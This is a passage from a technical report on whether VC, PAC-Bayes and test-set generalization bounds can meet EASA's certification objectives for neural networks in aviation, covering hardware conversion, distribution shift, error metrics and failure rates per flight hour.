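| LM-09 | trained | measure performance on the test data and document the result |
| LM-14 | trained | "verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set" |
| IMP-06 | inference | verify that conversion "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" |
| IMP-08 | inference | measure performance on the test data again and explain any difference in the metrics |

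The results of both performance tests go into the safety assessment. In slides for a July 2024 conference, EASA (2024) worded LM-04 slightly differently, asking for "guarantees" that may support the safety case.

The concept paper illustrates LM-04 with a bound based on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that networks of a given design can label in every possible way. If d is this dimension, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between the training error and the expected error in operation is less than

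√( [ d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ) ] / n ).

For networks with several layers, d is typically larger than the number of weights. Even if d were only 836,400, the number of weights in the running example, limiting the gap to one percentage point would take about 100 billion images.

EASA says that bounds for large models are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it does not rule out sharper bounds in future. For now, it points applicants addressing LM-04 to bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set in addition to the training data.

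This weakens the case for PAC-Bayes in aviation. Its main practical advantage is that all the labelled data can contribute to training, but LM-09 requires a separate test set whatever bound the applicant offers. EASA also wants that test set to share no data points with the training and validation sets, and warns that going back to change the data or the training may require a new test set.

LM-14 raises a further difficulty for anyone who deploys the mean network with a PAC-Bayes certificate. A low test error for the mean network does not verify a bound on the stochastic network, so the applicant would have to test the stochastic network too. But the labelled images used to test the mean network would already give a bound on the mean network itself. An applicant who uses a test-set bound for LM-04 cannot use the same images to confirm that bound independently.

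### What the reports with Daedalean say about bounds

EASA has written two reports on neural networks with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops flight control software. EASA's judgment that bounds for large models are too loose comes from the first report, published in 2020. The second, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), discusses a detector of other aircraft and examines how a guarantee can still hold after the move to aircraft hardware.

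Cima and colleagues point out that generalization bounds usually depend on the class of models, the data and the measured error, not on how training found the model. An applicant can therefore measure the converted network's error on the aircraft's own hardware and compute the guarantee for that network directly, without having to prove that the conversion preserved the guarantee. But the bound must cover the class of converted models, and aircraft hardware is not designed to process large data sets.

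This reasoning works for a VC bound, which holds for every network in the class at once, but not for a PAC-Bayes bound, which holds for every posterior. An applicant who wanted to apply PAC-Bayes directly to the converted network would have to build a posterior around it, and the resulting certificate would again cover random draws from that posterior.

Cima and colleagues mention PAC-Bayes bounds among those that require extra optimization or transformation of the model. They also cite Dziugaite and Roy's work as an example of deriving a bound from the stability of trained weights under noise. An applicant with a fixed network would still need one of the links in the table above.

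### A disagreement bound for the conversion step

Where an applicant does want to carry a guarantee across the conversion, Cima and colleagues list conditions that could justify it. Let f be the trained model and Tf the model after conversion. The strongest condition is that both give identical outputs for every possible input. A weaker one is that their outputs always differ by less than some small ε. Weaker still is agreement on average over the inputs met in operation, for example

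P( Tf(x) = f(x) ) > 1 − ε′.

For a classifier, this means the disagreement rate is below ε′. The converted network's risk is therefore less than the trained network's risk plus ε′, by the same argument that links the mean network to the stochastic one.

A disagreement bound could therefore be used at this step, and it would probably be much tighter than one between a random network and its mean. Suppose the trained mean network has a test-set error limit of 2.1%, and the converted version gives a different label on 5 of 100,000 unlabelled images. If we allow a 1% chance that the disagreement bound fails, the disagreement rate is at most 0.013%, so the converted network's error limit is still about 2.1%.

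The method could also help when the aircraft's hardware is slow. If the hardware can process only 1,000 images and there are no disagreements, the upper limit on the converted network's error rate is about 2.6%. Testing the converted network directly on 1,000 labelled images, with 19 errors, would give a limit of about 2.9% at the same confidence.

But it would not satisfy EASA's objectives by itself. IMP-08 still requires a test of the converted network on labelled data, and EASA expects IMP-06 to need specific methods such as formal verification, which proves properties mathematically. Average agreement can also miss a conversion fault that appears only in rare conditions. For example, if a number overflows only when the camera points straight at the sun, a sample without such images will not reveal the fault.

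Replacing random weights with their means would also need attention in this process. EASA separates conversions that leave a network's behaviour unchanged from changes that can alter it, such as pruning (removing parts of the network). Applicants must assess changes of the second kind before the trained model is verified. Using the mean weights seems to belong with these changes, but it could be mistaken for a routine conversion because one step that EASA describes is turning the weight variables into constants after training. In an ordinary network this does not affect the outputs, but in a stochastic network it would remove the randomness that the certificate depends on.

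A stochastic network deployed as it is would also be awkward to verify. One of EASA's suggested checks is that the trained and converted models give the same results on the same test data. Two correct copies of a stochastic network would fail this check unless they used the same random numbers.

### Whether future inputs resemble the sample

A certificate does not guarantee anything about images from a new distribution, but if the change in distribution is known, one can work out how much the risk could rise. If no kind of image becomes more than c times as common as in the original distribution, the risk can rise by at most a factor of c. For example, if images taken into low sun go from 5% of the original distribution to 20% in service, and no other kind becomes more common, then c is 4. The 2.79% limit rises to 11.2%, because all the errors could have been on images with low sun. If a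 kind of image was absent from the original distribution, no value of c is large enough, so this method gives no limit.

EASA makes applicants define the operating conditions in advance and check that the test data cover all of them. Cima and colleagues call it "an essential prerequisite" that inputs fit the distribution identified during development, and they discuss monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs in flight. A monitor can limit the consequences of a new kind of image, but the safety argument must then account for the images the monitor misses.

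Checking coverage is hard. MLEAP, a research project that EASA commissioned from Airbus Protect and two partners, tested tools for judging whether a data set is complete and representative. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP* (2024), identified more than fifteen factors that affect these properties and found that no tool could isolate even a few of them. The tools were useful, but an expert had to interpret their results.

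Good test coverage can also conflict with the random sampling that a statistical limit requires. EASA wants tests to include rare and extreme cases, with synthetic data where appropriate. A test set with many such cases is not a random sample of normal flights, so a limit computed from it applies to flights where fog and glare are as common as in the test set. An engineer can avoid this by calculating a separate limit for each condition and weighting the limits by how often each condition occurs in service.

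### Whether the error rate measures the harm

Suppose that 1% of the images contain another aircraft. A detector that always reports an empty sky would miss every aircraft but err on only 1% of images, well within the 2.79% limit. Its makers could still truthfully say that it endangers the plane on at most 2.79% of images.

The remedy is to certify the harmful error separately, which here is the share of aircraft that the detector misses. This leaves much less data, because only about 600 of 60,000 images would contain an aircraft. Even if the detector missed none of them, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 0.6% at 97.5% confidence. If it made no errors on all 60,000 images, the limit on the overall error rate would be about a hundred times lower.

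One of MLEAP's test cases, a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, has a similar problem. Its target is to get no more than 10% of words wrong, which it could meet even if it got one digit of the altitude wrong in every twelve-word instruction. Galibert and colleagues warn that standard error measures do not always capture the performance that matters in an industrial application.

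PAC-Bayes allows a better measure, because the PAC-Bayes-kl bound also holds for losses that take any value between 0 and 1. For example, missing an aircraft on a collision course could have a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.05. But someone must choose these weights, and the certificate bounds the average weighted loss, not the probability of a collision. That probability also depends on the pilot, the other aircraft and the time left to react.

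Even with the right loss, the average can be low when the network always fails in one condition. Each condition can instead be certified separately, but the limits are then looser. If 60,000 images are split equally among 20 conditions and the network makes no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.22% for each condition, with 97.5% confidence that all 20 limits hold together. A single limit on the overall average would be 0.006%. In addition to the average, EASA has objectives for stability under small disturbances and for performance in adverse conditions, including edge cases.

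### The lowest limit that the data allow

The 2.79% certificate is too high for most safety purposes. A better network would have a lower certificate, but the size of the data set limits how low it can go.

Suppose the stochastic network makes no errors at all on the sample and the posterior is identical to the prior, so both the empirical Gibbs risk and the divergence are zero. The left-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound becomes −ln(1 − L(Q)), which is almost equal to L(Q) when the risk is small. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.025, the bound is therefore

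L(Q) ≤ ln(2√60,000 / 0.025) / 60,000 ≈ 0.00016,

or about 1.6 errors in 10,000. No posterior can get a lower certificate from this bound with this much data. If half the images go to training the prior, as in the running example, the floor is 3.2 in 10,000. Both figures leave out the small allowance for estimating the Gibbs risk from sampled weights.

A test-set bound also has a minimum, but a lower one. With no errors on 60,000 test images, the bound is 0.6 in 10,000 at the same confidence.

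The chance that the certificate is wrong, δ, can be made far smaller without raising the floor on the certified error rate by much, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing δ from 2.5% to one in a billion raises the floor from 1.6 to only 4.5 in 10,000. Lowering the floor itself is harder, since a limit ten times lower takes more than ten times as much data.

For large aeroplanes, EASA's certification guidance requires that a failure that could destroy the aircraft have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for failures it classes as hazardous and 10⁻⁵ for those it classes as major. The floor of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ is numerically much larger than all of these, but it is a rate per image and must be converted to a rate per flight hour before it can be compared with them.

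### From errors per decision to failures per flight hour

If the detector examines ten images per second, it makes 36,000 decisions per hour. At 1.6 errors per 10,000 decisions, it would make about six errors per hour. If each error counted as a major failure, the error rate would have to be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per image to meet the 10⁻⁵ requirement.

Missing an aircraft in a single image is usually harmless, however, because the system combines successive images to track it. Suppose a failure means missing the same aircraft in three images in a row, and for simplicity that there is always one in view. Failures would occur about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour if misses were independent, but about twice per hour if misses always came in runs of three. These rates differ by a factor of more than ten million, even though the error rate per image is the same. The certificate contains no information about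 how errors cluster in time, so it does not help to decide between them. Misses in successive images probably do cluster, since the images show nearly the same scene.

A system that makes one decision per flight is easier to assess. If a flight lasts two hours and one wrong decision is a major failure, the requirement of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour allows an error probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per decision. Showing this with 97.5% confidence takes about 184,000 test examples without an error. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound would need about 550,000, even with zero divergence. For the 10⁻⁹ requirement, the numbers rise to 1.8 billion and 7.9 billion.

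One can also avoid the conversion by treating each flight hour as a single data point, as the robotics researchers did with each environment. A test-set bound then requires about 370,000 independent flight hours without a failure to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 3.7 billion to support 10⁻⁹. A large fleet could conceivably log enough hours for the first rate, but not for the second.

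Testing can partly avoid these limits when a network imitates an existing program. Another of MLEAP's test cases is a network that reproduces the lookup tables of a collision avoidance system for drones. The tables give the correct answer for any entry, so labels take almost no effort to produce and the test set can be very large. EASA allows test data for such networks to come entirely from the model they imitate. The resulting bound applies to differences from the tables, so it covers collisions only to the extent that the tables are safe.

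For ordinary software, aviation normally relies on rigorous development and verification rather than a failure probability. The rigour required depends on the assurance level, which runs from A, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. A generalization bound therefore does not have to establish a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ by itself, but it cannot replace the other evidence. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA will at first accept no machine learning in items at level A or B. The strictest requirement a network is likely to face at first is therefore the one for major failures, level C.

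### Support for using bounds, and doubts about it

Supporters of generalization bounds see them as the link between machine learning and ordinary safety engineering, which already works with probabilities of failure. Cima and colleagues call the ability to ensure correct behaviour on unseen data from the right distribution "the basis for deploying machine learning in safety-critical settings".

An engineer could in principle enter a bound into a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. If the detector misses at most 2.79% of aircraft and the pilot overlooks 10%, then both would miss the same aircraft at most 0.28% of the time, provided their misses are independent. Independence is doubtful, because glare affects both the camera and the pilot. Without it, the bound on both missing the same aircraft rises to the detector's own 2.79%.

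In MLEAP's experiments, Galibert and colleagues found that bounds could be precise for networks of moderate size, which increased confidence that performance on the test data would persist. For deep networks, the bounds were inconclusive. They also found that some measures based on the size of the weights fall as generalization gets worse, whereas they would have to rise to be useful in a bound. They stress that all such guarantees depend on assumptions about data quality, and they recommend supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulations and a close analysis of errors, particularly where even a tiny error rate is unacceptable. These conclusions are the contractors' and do not bind EASA.

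Picard-Weibel and colleagues criticize PAC-Bayes with a learned prior as a complicated way to obtain a test-set bound. This criticism matters more in a safety argument, because an assessor must understand and check every additional step. A posterior, a prior, a divergence and 150,000 sampled networks are harder to audit than a count of test errors.

The first American case used more familiar evidence. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a function at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company's initial submission to the Federal Aviation Administration covered the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The company and the agency then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing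 rules.

### The state of the rules in 2026

EASA began turning its guidance into rules in November 2025 with a draft, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act and intended to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning and addresses assurance, human factors and ethics. It provides a general framework, which a second proposal will apply to the rules for each area of aviation.

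The rules were still unfinished in September 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. EASA had also issued a newer concept paper in June, so the wording of LM-04 and the related objectives may change.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, has been drafting a technical standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EASA's 2024 concept paper lists the committee's work as unfinished and says further progress will help complete the guidance on how to meet the objectives.

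Outside aviation, no published safety case for a frontier AI model appears to rely on a PAC-Bayes certificate or a similar generalization bound. Developers argue mainly from tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and monitoring.
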